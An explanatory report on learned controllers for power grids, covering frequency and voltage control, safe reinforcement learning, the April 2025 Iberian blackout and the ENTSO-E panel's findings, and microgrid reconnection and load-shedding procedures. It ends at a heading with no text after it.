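# Learned controllers for power systems: preventing blackouts and falling back to the national grid

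## How a power grid stays up and where a learned controller fits

A learned controller is a program that operates electrical equipment, such as a battery, a generator or a substation switch, using a policy trained on data or in a simulator. Most controllers on today's grids follow rules or equations that engineers wrote by hand. Interest in learned controllers has grown with the spread of solar panels, wind farms, batteries and electric cars, which make a power system harder to model and its next hour harder to predict. A trained neural network also returns commands quickly because it doesn't have to solve a large optimisation problem for each one. However, a wrong command to one device can cut off power to people who have no connection with that device.

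In a conventional grid, power stations feed high-voltage transmission lines, which carry bulk power between regions. Distribution networks then deliver it to customers at lower voltages. The national grid, which many papers call the main grid, is the interconnected network that covers one or more countries. A microgrid is a local set of generators, batteries and loads that can run connected to the national grid or separately from it.

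### Frequency and voltage

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. On an AC grid, any mismatch changes the frequency, which is nominally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Conventional generators have heavy rotors that spin in step with this frequency. When a power station drops out, the remaining rotors supply the missing power from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Surplus generation speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency.

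How fast the frequency falls depends on how much energy the rotors hold. Kinetic energy goes with the square of speed, so a drop of one per cent in frequency releases about two per cent of the stored energy E. If the grid is short of power by an amount ΔP, the rotors lose energy at the rate ΔP, and near the nominal frequency f0 this gives

rate of change of frequency = ΔP · f0 / (2E)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid whose rotors store 200,000 megawatt-seconds (MW·s) of kinetic energy loses a 1,000 MW power station. The frequency starts to fall at 1,000 × 50 / 400,000 = 0.125 Hz per second. If nothing corrected the imbalance, it would reach 49 Hz in about eight seconds.

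These numbers are realistic. According to the Nordic Analysis Group's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025), a report on joint studies by the region's transmission operators, the Nordic grid held 194,000 MW·s on average in 2024. The largest single loss those operators plan for is 1,450 MW, the full output of the Swedish reactor Oskarshamn 3. After that loss, they have to keep the frequency at or above 49.0 Hz, because massive load shedding begins below that level. Load shedding deliberately disconnects some customers so that the rest of the system survives. At 48.8 Hz and below, the shedding is indiscriminate.

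Automatic controls stop the fall in frequency by releasing reserve power from generators, batteries and links to neighbouring grids, but this power has to arrive in time. The Nordic operators use 100,000 MW·s as their case of very low stored energy. At that level, the formula gives a fall of 0.36 Hz per second after a loss of 1,450 MW, so the frequency would reach 49.0 Hz in less than three seconds. In the operators' simulations of this case, roughly 300 MW of a special fast reserve kept the frequency above 49.0 Hz, while an extra 600 MW of the ordinary, slower disturbance reserve did not. Hours with low stored energy are also becoming more common, because solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and do not by themselves add a rotor that spins in step with the grid. The Nordic grid spent 88 hours below 150,000 MW·s in 2022 and 339 hours in 2024,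 but it did not go below 120,000 MW·s in either year.

Frequency is practically the same across a whole interconnected grid. Voltage differs from place to place, and much of the difference comes from reactive power. In an alternating-current circuit, some of the power flows into the magnetic and electric fields of lines, motors and transformers and back out again in every cycle. This reactive power does no net work, but it loads the wires and shifts the voltage. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, use a common linear approximation for a distribution line:

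V(far end) = V(near end) − 2(rP + xQ)

Here V is the square of the voltage, r and x are the line's resistance and reactance, and P and Q are the active and reactive power flowing towards the far end. At noon on a sunny day, a street with many solar panels sends power back up the line, so P turns negative and the voltage at the far end rises, sometimes past the usual limit of 5 per cent above nominal. The inverters that connect the panels can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which makes Q positive. Many use a fixed curve to set reactive power based on the measured voltage.

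When equipment that was helping to hold the voltage down disconnects because the voltage is too high, the voltage at nearby equipment can rise further. This kind of voltage rise drove the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

### One failure and the next

Lines and power stations will sometimes fail, so operators run the grid in a state that can absorb a failure. The N-1 rule requires that a grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's guideline for running transmission systems, contains a version of this rule. After any contingency on a prepared list, the system must remain within its security limits once the operator's remedial actions have taken effect. Even when every voltage and flow is within limits, the regulation classes a system as being in an "alert state" if its reserve capacity is down by more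 than 20 per cent for over 30 minutes and the operator has no means to make up the shortfall.

An example with three parallel lines shows why the rule matters. Together the lines feed a city, and each is rated for 100 MW. If each carries 80 MW, all three are within their rating and the city receives 240 MW. If a storm then takes out one line, the other two carry 120 MW each. Their protection (the fixed automatic devices that disconnect equipment when voltage, current or frequency leaves set limits) trips them both, and the city loses power. If each line had been carrying 66 MW before the storm, the other two would have carried 99 MW each and stayed in service.

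A chain of disconnections like the first one is called a cascade. Each protective device works as designed and saves the line it guards, but together the disconnections cause the damage. In real networks, lines share power according to their electrical properties rather than equally, and a moderately overloaded line may take minutes to heat up before it has to be disconnected. That delay often gives operators time to act.

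The 66 MW case is safe against only one failure. After that, the two remaining lines carry 99 MW each, and losing another would put 198 MW on the last. So the operator has to cut the total to 100 MW, or find another route for the power, before anything else fails. The margin also costs money every day, because a third of the lines' capacity sits unused in case of a rare event. A controller that minimizes cost will tend to use up this margin unless something prevents it.

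### Layers of control

No single program runs a grid. Control comes in layers, which differ mainly in how much time they have.

| Layer | Time available | What it does | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Disconnects faulty or overloaded equipment | Su and colleagues judge them unsuitable |
| Automatic control | Seconds, sometimes less | Holds frequency and voltage | Proposed for converters, inverters and emergency load shedding |
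| Dispatch and switching | Minutes | Sets the output of generators and batteries, opens and closes lines | Proposed widely, above all for dispatch |
| Planning | Hours to a day ahead | Chooses which power stations will run | Proposed in a few studies |

The case against learning is strong at the fastest layer, where a protective relay has to respond correctly within milliseconds to every type of fault in every place. Fixed logic already does this, and Su and colleagues point out that no training run can be guaranteed to cover all of these faults.

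One layer up, researchers have proposed learned controllers for frequency. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fast Frequency Control in Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2020), from ETH Zurich, the University of Novi Sad and the Swiss grid operator, describes a central program that collects generator frequencies after a disturbance and adjusts the output of power-electronic converters to keep the frequency within its thresholds. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) keeps a classic controller in the loop, whose structure ensures that the frequency returns to nominal and that the generators share the work at least cost. The neural network shapes only the response in the first moments after the disturbance. The second design seems more reassuring because recovery does not depend on how well the neural network was trained. But both teams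 tested in simulation, on standard test grids with 14 and 39 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet), which are far smaller than a national grid.

Dispatch, which means deciding how much each generator and battery should produce, accounts for more papers than any other use that Su and colleagues surveyed. Yet they also list "core power grid dispatch" among the tasks for which the method is unsuitable, because a learned policy may occasionally breach a limit while conventional optimisation gives firmer assurances. The two statements are compatible if learned controllers stay at the edges of the grid, and several of the dispatch papers do concern microgrids or distribution networks.

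Actual deployments are even further from the grid. The survey's examples are mostly cooling systems and single power plants. In Google's data centres, a learned program took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose cooling settings, which the local control system verified before carrying them out. In live trials at two other sites, a related program cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent. At four large coal-fired plants in China, a learned controller called DeepThermal tuned combustion and raised efficiency by at most 0.52 per cent in trials of an hour or so. We can learn little about cascades from these results, because a poor command in a cooling plant warms a room slowly enough for people to notice.

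### Reinforcement learning and its limits

Most of these programs come out of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Bui, Das and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications*, describe it as a loop with four parts, and a house battery can stand in for any of the larger systems. The state is what the program has to go on: the battery's charge, the household's demand, the output of the solar panels, the price of electricity. The action is the power at which to charge or discharge for the next few minutes. The reward is a number that scores the result, here the electricity bill with a minus sign. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, nowadays usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

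J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ]

where r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. A typical algorithm adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time in whatever direction raises J.

J does not include line ratings. Su and colleagues explain why the obvious remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a limit is broken, often works poorly. If the penalty weight is small, training may produce a policy that ignores the limit. If it is large, the policy becomes too cautious and never explores the better options. With a weight in between, the policy may operate close to the limit and occasionally exceed it.

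If the reward for the three lines is one point per megawatt-hour delivered, running each line at 80 MW earns 240 points an hour, and running each at 66 MW earns 198. If one of the lines fails every 10,000 hours on average and the designer deducts 100,000 points for a blackout, the expected deduction at 80 MW is 10 points an hour, which is less than the 42 points gained. So the policy that maximises J runs the lines at 80 MW, even though a line failure will then cause a blackout. The deduction would have to exceed 420,000 points to make 66 MW the better choice, and the designer can calculate that threshold only from the failure rate, which is hard to estimate for rare events.

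A hard constraint removes the trade-off between reward and the risk of line failure. If no command may load a line above 66 MW, the reward for exceeding that limit makes no difference, and nobody has to estimate how often lines fail. However, the constraint requires a good model of where the power will flow after each command.

A limit on an average falls between the two. In a constrained Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for this work, the expected total of some cost over time has to stay below a threshold. Bui and colleagues distinguish this from a stricter version in which the limit must hold at every step. The difference is large in practice. A line rated at 100 MW that carries 60 MW for 59 minutes and 140 MW for one minute averages only about 61 MW over the hour, but its protection may well have tripped it in that one minute. Su and colleagues say that most power-system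 limits have to hold at every instant, but 12 of the 20 dispatch papers in their table impose them only cumulatively.

Safe reinforcement learning includes several families of methods. Lagrangian relaxation, the most common, adjusts the penalty weight during training. Barrier functions add a term that grows without bound as the system nears a limit, and Gaussian-process methods estimate how uncertain the program is and keep it away from regions where uncertainty is high. According to Su and colleagues, these three methods can encourage compliance but can't guarantee it. Robust methods train against a simulated adversary or the worst plausible conditions, which also reduces violations without ruling them out. Three other families are stronger. Projection moves a policy or action back into the permitted region. Safety layers and shields block or correct an unsafe command before it reaches the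 equipment. Lyapunov methods require an energy-like quantity to keep falling, so that the system settles after a disturbance. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) applied the Lyapunov approach to the first automatic response after a loss of generation.

Even the strong guarantees hold only for the designer's model of the grid, which may differ from the real grid. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) define a system as safe if it never leaves a set of safe states once it has started there, and they list the problems that remain unsolved. A Lyapunov proof may not hold when a neural network only approximates the Lyapunov function, or when conditions drift away from the training data. A filter that enforces hard limits may have no permitted action to choose, or may bring the system to a standstill.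 Su and colleagues therefore recommend backing up any of these methods in service with independent verification, wider margins, or a fallback.

### Two meanings of fallback

The word "fallback" has two meanings in this field, and papers are not always clear about which one applies. A fallback supply is another source of electricity, such as the national grid or a diesel generator, that takes over when the main source cannot meet demand. A fallback controller is a simpler, better understood program that takes over when the learned controller's decisions are unsafe or uncertain.

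The house battery described earlier can have a fallback supply without a fallback controller. The national grid supplies the house when the battery empties on a dark winter evening. But a learned controller is the only program that runs the battery, so if a faulty sensor leads it to charge at full power through the most expensive hour, no other program takes over. The lights stay on, and the owner may learn of the fault only from the bill. If the same battery were in a mountain cabin with no grid connection, and a ten-line program took over whenever the learned controller's commands looked wrong, the cabin would have a fallback controller but no fallback supply. After a week of snow on the panels, the lights would go out however well both programs worked.

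The national grid can cover a site's shortfall only up to the site's import limit, the most power it may draw through its connection. The grid must supply that power from the same rotors and reserves it uses for any other disturbance. If a thousand sites each begin to draw 1 MW in the same second, the effect on frequency is the same as losing a 1,000 MW power station. With 200,000 MW·s of energy stored in the rotors, frequency would fall by 0.125 Hz per second.

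## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The national grid, which most sites use as their fallback supply, can also fail. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people lost power in a blackout across continental Spain and Portugal. Nobody has traced the event to a learned controller, but automatic devices caused most of it, and many of them disconnected to protect a single plant or transformer.

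EU law requires an expert panel to investigate a blackout of this size. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set one up two weeks after the blackout, with 49 members from grid operators and regulators. Experts from Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout did not affect, led the panel. It published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the most severe on the European power system in over 20 years and the first in which rising voltage drove the cascade.

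### The oscillations and their cure

The morning was ordinary for a sunny spring day, with high solar and wind output in the south-west and Spain exporting up to 5 GW. According to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine that summarised the factual report, the voltage in Spain became more variable from about 9:00. Shortly after 10:30, it briefly approached 435 kV in part of the 400 kV network.

Spain also had few conventional power stations running that could help regulate voltage. Enlit World reported that the Spanish government's investigation found the number connected that day was the lowest since the start of the year. One unit in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule the evening before the blackout. According to Gouverneur (2025), who presented the panel's factual findings in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, the Spanish operator replaced it overnight, then ran security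 assessments in the morning and concluded that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day.

Then the grid began to oscillate. In an oscillation, groups of generators or converters push power back and forth, making voltage and frequency swing too. The first episode lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 swings per second, and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The panel traced it to unstable power-electronic converters in one area of southern Spain. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, at about 0.2 swings per second, and followed a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the continental grid swing against each other.

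Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol by switching in extra lines, cutting exports to France and setting the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant power. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose. A high-voltage line behaves partly like a capacitor and constantly produces reactive power, but it also absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current it carries. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more than it absorbs. The extra lines and smaller exports reduced the load on each line, which pushed the voltage up.

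When the voltage dipped during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Those reactors were still off when the voltage rose again a few minutes later.

### From the voltage rise to the collapse

At 12:32:00 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kV. Less than 90 seconds later, the whole peninsula had lost power. The times and megawatts of the three large trips below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's presentation of its findings. The other entries are based on Modern Power Systems and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report.

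| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| Same period | Smaller wind and solar units ramp down or disconnect | 208 MW |
| Same period | Net demand on distribution networks rises | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
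| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the system collapses | |

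The first large loss of generation, at Granada, came while the transmission network there was still within its voltage limits. The 400 kV side of the transformer was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter limit of 420 kV that applies in most of Europe. The overvoltage protection acted on the 220 kV side, where the plants were connected.

Nineteen seconds later, the voltage near Badajoz was 435.4 kV, although that reading may already include the effect of the trip. Plants as far apart as Segovia and Huelva then disconnected within about a second.

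The lost generation then pulled Spain and Portugal out of step with the rest of Europe. Generators on both sides of the Pyrenees normally turn together, and the power that flows through the lines between them keeps them together. In a simple model, that flow is

P = (V1 · V2 / X) · sin δ

where V1 and V2 are the voltages at the two ends, X is the reactance of the connection and δ is the angle by which one side leads the other. As plants in Spain disconnected, the peninsula slowed down and drew more power from France, so δ grew. Beyond 90 degrees, a larger angle transfers less power, and the connection can no longer pull the two sides back together. Protection on the French lines detected the loss of synchronism and opened them. The direct-current link, still in its constant-power setting, went on sending power out of Spain until it tripped more than two seconds later.

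Recovery began at 12:43, when Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, energised its first substation, Hernani, from France. Operators also used black starts, in which a power station starts without supply from the grid and feeds a small area around it. Eight such islands were running in Spain by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Several other black starts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from their neighbours. Portugal reconnected to the continental frequency through Spain at 18:36. Its transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 on 29 April, and Spain's at about 04:00, so restoration took roughly 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in Spain. Failures of voice communications at distribution companies and power stations slowed the work.

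### How a voltage cascade works

In a voltage cascade, each generator that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, and the resulting rise in voltage may bring the next one to the level at which its own protection trips it. On high-voltage lines, where reactance is much larger than resistance, the voltage formula given earlier for a distribution line reduces to a rule of thumb:

relative rise in voltage ≈ lost absorption / short-circuit capacity

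The short-circuit capacity at a point on the grid measures how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage there. Suppose it is 10,000 MVA and three solar plants at that point each absorb 150 Mvar of reactive power. Losing one plant raises the voltage by 1.5 per cent, or about 6 kV on a 400 kV grid. The plants' relays are set to trip at 432, 437 and 442 kV, and the voltage is 430 kV. A small change elsewhere lifts it to 433 kV, which trips the first plant. The voltage rises to 439 kV and trips the second, then to 445 kV and trips the third, which brings it to 451 kV. The initial 3 kV rise has grown to 21 kV, even though every relay worked as set. If the first relay had been set at 437 kV like the second, no plant would have tripped.

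The real figures are similar in size. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) reports that 165 Mvar of reactive power accompanied the 355 MW at Granada.

Disconnecting customers relieves overloaded parallel lines, but in a voltage cascade it pushes the voltage higher, because it lightens the load on the lines and removes motors and other loads that absorb reactive power. Each generator that trips also takes away active power, which makes the frequency fall. The right remedy for falling frequency is load shedding, which makes the overvoltage worse.

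Overvoltage also leaves operators less time than an overloaded line, which often gives them minutes to act. Some of the Spanish plants disconnected the instant their relays measured too high a voltage. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication for protection engineers, the operators' calculations that morning had shown the system to be N-1 secure, but such calculations normally assume that healthy plants nearby will stay connected.

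### What the panel found

The panel found that a combination of factors caused the blackout. Damian Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, told Euronews (2026) that it was "a perfect storm of multiple factors". Most of the factors concern voltage, and the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Spanish rules required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to active power. A plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar will absorb only 10 Mvar when it cuts its output to 50 MW, however high the voltage is. So when large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW after 12:32, they also absorbed less of the reactive power that was pushing the voltage up. Some plants could change their output almost instantly because nothing limited how fast they ramped.

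Conventional power stations had to follow a reference value for reactive power, but only 75 per cent of the time. Several large units failed to do even that. The rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond to a change in voltage, and generators faced no financial consequences for falling short.

The shunt reactors could have helped, but control-room staff had to decide on each one and switch it by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and nobody had time to connect the rest.

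The margin between normal operating voltage and disconnection was also small. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. Many disconnected at lower voltages. The panel found overvoltage relays set below the required levels, relays without the time delay needed to ignore a brief spike, and relays that measured the voltage in the wrong place. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that violated the requirements.

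Small solar installations added to the rise in voltage. Data from two inverter manufacturers show that rooftop systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose. Each of these systems is below 1 MW, and neither the transmission operators nor the local distribution companies could monitor or control most of them. When they disconnect, the houses they supply draw more power from the transmission grid. This changes the flows so that some lines are more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage again. It is unclear how much of the 317 MW increase in net demand came from rooftop systems. Modern Power Systems noted in its account of the factual report that some of it may have been a real increase in consumption.

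The defence plans worked as designed in both countries. When the frequency fell, automatic load shedding disconnected pumps and then other customers. By then Spain had lost more than 2 GW of generation, and the shedding could not bring the voltage down. In some places it probably removed generation as well, since disconnecting a street also disconnects its solar generation. The panel also simulated a grid with more energy stored in heavy rotors, which many people had suggested after the blackout, but Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism in the simulation.

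The overvoltage in Spain was too short to count as a violation on Europe's official scale for grading incidents. The voltage stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. None of the oscillations met the scale's criteria either. The blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces the relevant part of the final report.

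### The recommendations

The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to the root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. It recommended that generators adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, instead of running at a fixed power factor. Operators should switch shunt reactors automatically and monitor their reactive power reserves in real time. Spain should keep its 400 kV network within the European range of 380 to 420 kV, and renewable plants should change their output more gradually.

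Other recommendations address the disconnections. Grid operators should check generators' protection settings and investigate each unexpected trip in normal operation, to find badly set relays before they contribute to a cascade. New rules should require small solar systems to ride through brief periods of high voltage. Defence plans should respond to fast changes in voltage as well as low frequency, and load shedding should avoid disconnecting feeders that are sending power back to the grid. For restoration, the panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and communications that keep working for at least 24 hours without public networks.

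ENTSO-E describes the solutions as "already technologically deployable", but the recommendations are voluntary. The panel noticed that the blackout's causes resembled those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe, and two of its recommendations amend ones from the investigation of that incident.

### Would AI have prevented it?

A few weeks after the blackout, David Dalrymple, director of the British government research programme Safeguarded AI, argued in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) that AI could help avert such events. He wrote that human operators watch thousands of data points with the help of systems that follow simple pre-programmed rules. An AI system could analyse all that data continuously, detect signs of trouble that people and present systems miss, and respond within milliseconds. He named two improvements for Spain: better decisions about when to charge and discharge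 storage, and renewable sources that deliver power without disturbing the grid's frequency.

Dalrymple argued that "probably safe" is not good enough for a power grid. Testing covers only a small part of what can happen, so good results do not prove how a system will behave in other conditions, and a patch for one failure may cause another. He wants an AI system to supply a mathematical proof that its actions keep the grid within stated limits. A separate program would check the proof before deployment, and operators would then monitor whether the real grid still matched the proof's assumptions.

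Dalrymple wrote in early June 2025, four months before the factual report, and said that the causes were still under investigation. The comparison below checks his first claim against the panel's findings, and is this report's analysis rather than the panel's.

The shunt reactors are the best case for faster decisions. About 42 per cent of their capacity was idle during the 57 seconds of rising voltage before the Granada trip, and another 19 seconds passed before the trips near Badajoz. An automatic switch could have connected idle reactors in that time. This would not have required learning, since a fixed rule can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a threshold. However, a 420 kV threshold on the 400 kV side at Granada would not have triggered the switch before the first trip, because the voltage there was only 417.9 kV. A program that predicted the voltage might have acted sooner,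 as might a fixed rule that responded to the speed of the rise. It would take a simulation to show whether the idle reactors were large enough and in the right places.

Better decisions earlier in the day might also have helped. In the ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the start of the voltage rise, a program that predicted how each damping measure would affect the voltage could have advised operators to reconnect the reactors. The choice not to replace the Andalusian unit is harder to judge. If the morning's security assessment assumed that power stations would supply the reactive power set by their reference values, it was too optimistic, and an AI system built on the same assumption would have been too. A system trained on the stations' measured output might have learned how far they usually fell short, which is the best argument in this episode for learning from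 data.

No control-room program could have fixed most of the other causes. Spanish rules held renewable plants to a fixed power factor, so they could not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, however quickly someone calculated the change needed. Regulation also set the permitted voltage range, which went up to 435 kV. A relay set too low trips a plant within a fraction of a second, so it has to be set correctly beforehand. Software could help find such relays by searching the records of everyday trips, but an engineer would still have to visit the plant or change the setting.

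Missing measurements limit an AI system as much as they limit a human operator. Nobody had live data from most of the rooftop systems. In October 2025, after five months of investigation, the panel still did not know why most of the plants in the third large trip had disconnected, and some Spanish companies had not supplied the information it requested.

Plants also contributed to the problem by changing their output quickly in response to schedules and market signals, because each change moved the voltage. Learned controllers in thousands of batteries and solar plants could produce larger steps if they reacted to prices even faster, unless something limited their ramp rates. Better use of storage, one of Dalrymple's two improvements, mainly addresses the balance between supply and demand, and the other concerns frequency, but on 28 April the voltage went wrong first.

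Dalrymple's demand for proof holds up better in this comparison, but the blackout shows how hard it would be to meet. Proving that a controller would keep the voltage below 435 kV after the loss of any one plant would have required a model of how every other plant responds. A model based on the grid code would have wrongly predicted that some plants would stay connected when they in fact tripped early. Dalrymple's guarantee holds only where the real grid matches the model, so he adds continuous monitoring. In Spain, that monitoring would have had to cover relay settings and rooftop inverters that no operator could see.

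## A microgrid that draws on the national grid when local supply falls short

Blackouts like the Iberian one are rare, and on a normal day a microgrid that runs short of power can draw on the national grid. The next step depends on whether the microgrid is already connected.

Suppose a cloud passes over the solar panels of a connected microgrid. Its loads go on drawing the same current, and because the national grid holds the voltage at the connection, the missing power flows in from outside almost instantly. No switch moves, and no program has to decide anything. The import is just what is left over:

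import = load − local generation − battery discharge

An islanded microgrid, which runs disconnected from the national grid, has to cover any shortfall itself. The shortfall falls on the grid-forming unit, the generator or battery inverter that sets the voltage and frequency the others follow. If this unit is a diesel generator whose rotor stores 1 MW·s and the island is suddenly 350 kW short, the formula for the rate of change of frequency gives a fall of 0.35 × 50 / 2 = 8.75 Hz per second. The frequency would pass 49 Hz in just over a tenth of a second unless the engine's speed control or a load-shedding relay acted first. A battery inverter has no rotor, so when demand exceeds its current limit the voltage sags instead, and protection may disconnect it. Connecting to the national grid takes seconds at best and often minutes, which is too slow to stop a collapse that has already begun.

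### Matching voltage, frequency and phase

Before the switch closes, the microgrid's voltage has to match the grid's in size, in frequency and in phase, meaning that the two waves peak at nearly the same moment. If the voltages are equal in size but one leads the other by an angle δ, the voltage across the open switch is

difference = 2V · sin(δ/2)

The voltage difference across the open switch is 26 per cent of the normal voltage V when the two sides are 15 degrees out of phase, and twice V at 180 degrees. Closing the switch turns that difference into a surge of current and abruptly forces any spinning generators into step. Danley (2019) warns in *Defining a Microgrid Using IEEE 2030.7*, a guide for US electric cooperatives, that closing out of phase can seriously damage local generators and protection equipment.

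IEEE 1547, the interconnection standard for local generators and batteries on 60 Hz distribution grids, limits all three differences, with tighter limits for larger sites (IEEE, 2018).

| Combined rating of the site's generators and batteries | Frequency difference | Voltage difference | Phase difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 kVA | 0.3 Hz | 10% | 20° |
| Over 500 to 1,500 kVA | 0.2 Hz | 5% | 15° |
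| Over 1,500 kVA | 0.1 Hz | 3% | 10° |

When two systems differ by 0.2 Hz, the angle between them changes by 72 degrees every second and completes a full circle every five seconds. It stays within the 15-degree limit on either side of zero for about 0.4 seconds of each circle, and the switch has to close in that time. If the frequencies are identical, the angle doesn't change, so two systems that start 90 degrees apart stay 90 degrees apart.

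The *Utility Microgrid Controller Test Plan* (2023), prepared by the US research organisation EPRI with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describes how a controller should reconnect a microgrid to the grid. The controller first checks that it has permission to reconnect and that the grid's voltage and frequency have been stable for a set delay. The default in IEEE 1547 is five minutes with the voltage between 91.7 and 105 per cent of nominal and the frequency between 59.5 and 60.1 Hz. The controller then sets the grid-forming unit to the voltage measured on the grid side and to the grid's nominal frequency, and enables a sync-check relay. The relay measures both sides of the switch and closes it only when all the differences between them are within tolerance. If the voltage angles don't line up, the controller slightly raises or lowers the microgrid's frequency until they do. Once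 the switch has closed, the grid-forming unit has to start following the grid's voltage and frequency.

In the passive version of the procedure, the controller adjusts nothing and waits for the two systems to synchronize on their own. EPRI warns that badly mismatched systems may never reconnect this way.

### What to leave outside the learned controller

A second standard, IEEE 2030.7, covers the microgrid controller. According to its abstract, the standard includes only functions above the level of individual components (IEEE, 2017). IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2017) describes the controller's two core functions. The dispatch function calculates how much each generator and battery should produce and which controllable loads should be on, whether the microgrid is connected to the grid or islanded. The transition function handles switching between these two modes, including reconnection.

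Dispatch is a reasonable job for a learned controller. The best use of a battery depends on weather, prices and habits that are hard to write down as rules, and a mediocre decision usually costs little money. Transition is a worse fit because engineers already know the correct procedure, so training would add little, and one wrong closure can wreck a generator. A learned controller can request a connection, but a fixed sequence should carry it out, and the sync-check relay should be able to block it. Protection, emergency load shedding and enforcement of the import limit also belong outside the learned controller, since they must work even when it is wrong.

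In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids*, Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) describe three levels of control. The first keeps the microgrid stable from moment to moment, the second corrects voltage and frequency, and the third manages the battery and trade with the grid for profit. They train a learned controller only for the third level and note that classical methods can handle the first two. Their program also reduces any command that would overcharge or over-drain the battery before it takes effect, and penalizes the controller for such commands during training.

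### A shortfall larger than the connection

Take a connected site with a load of 900 kW. Its solar panels produce 300 kW and its battery can deliver 250 kW, which leaves a shortfall of 350 kW. If the import limit is 300 kW, the site has to shed 50 kW:

load to shed = load − solar − battery − import limit = 900 − 300 − 250 − 300 = 50 kW

Staying within the import limit would take 300 kW from the battery, which can supply only 250 kW. A safety layer that could correct battery commands but not disconnect loads would therefore have no safe command available.

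A sensible order of decisions is:

1. Compare the forecast load with the forecast local supply, and estimate how long any gap will last.
2. Discharge the battery at a rate it can sustain for that long, without touching its reserve.
3. Import up to the limit, less a small margin for measurement error.
4. Shed whatever load remains uncovered, starting with the least important.
5. Restore loads in the opposite order, one block at a time, once supply has recovered.

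EPRI sorts loads into critical, priority and interruptible, and tests whether a controller restores them in that order. One of its measures counts how often a controller serves a non-critical load while a critical one doesn't get enough power. For the 900 kW site, the critical loads might be medical equipment, communications and the control system. Refrigeration and water pumps might be priority loads, and car charging and water heating might be interruptible.

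The site can limit shedding to 50 kW only while the battery lasts. Suppose the battery has 500 kWh above its reserve and the shortfall lasts four hours. If it discharges at 250 kW, it reaches its reserve after two hours, and the site then has to shed 300 kW. If it discharges at 125 kW, it lasts all four hours, and the site sheds a steady 175 kW. The table shows the load each plan serves, in kilowatts.

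| Group | Demand | 250 kW discharge, hours 1–2 | 250 kW discharge, hours 3–4 | 125 kW discharge, all four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Priority | 300 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Interruptible | 200 | 150 | 0 | 25 |

Both plans leave 700 kWh of demand unserved, but the slower discharge limits the cuts to car charging and water heating. To choose it, the controller has to predict at the start that the shortfall will last four hours. The value of a good forecast here is probably the best argument for a learned controller at a site like this.

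If the same site were islanded when the shortfall began, it would have to shed the full 350 kW at once, which takes all of the interruptible group and half of the priority group. Only then could it start synchronizing with the grid. After the switch closed, it could restore 300 kW, leaving 50 kW shed.

### AutoGrid AI

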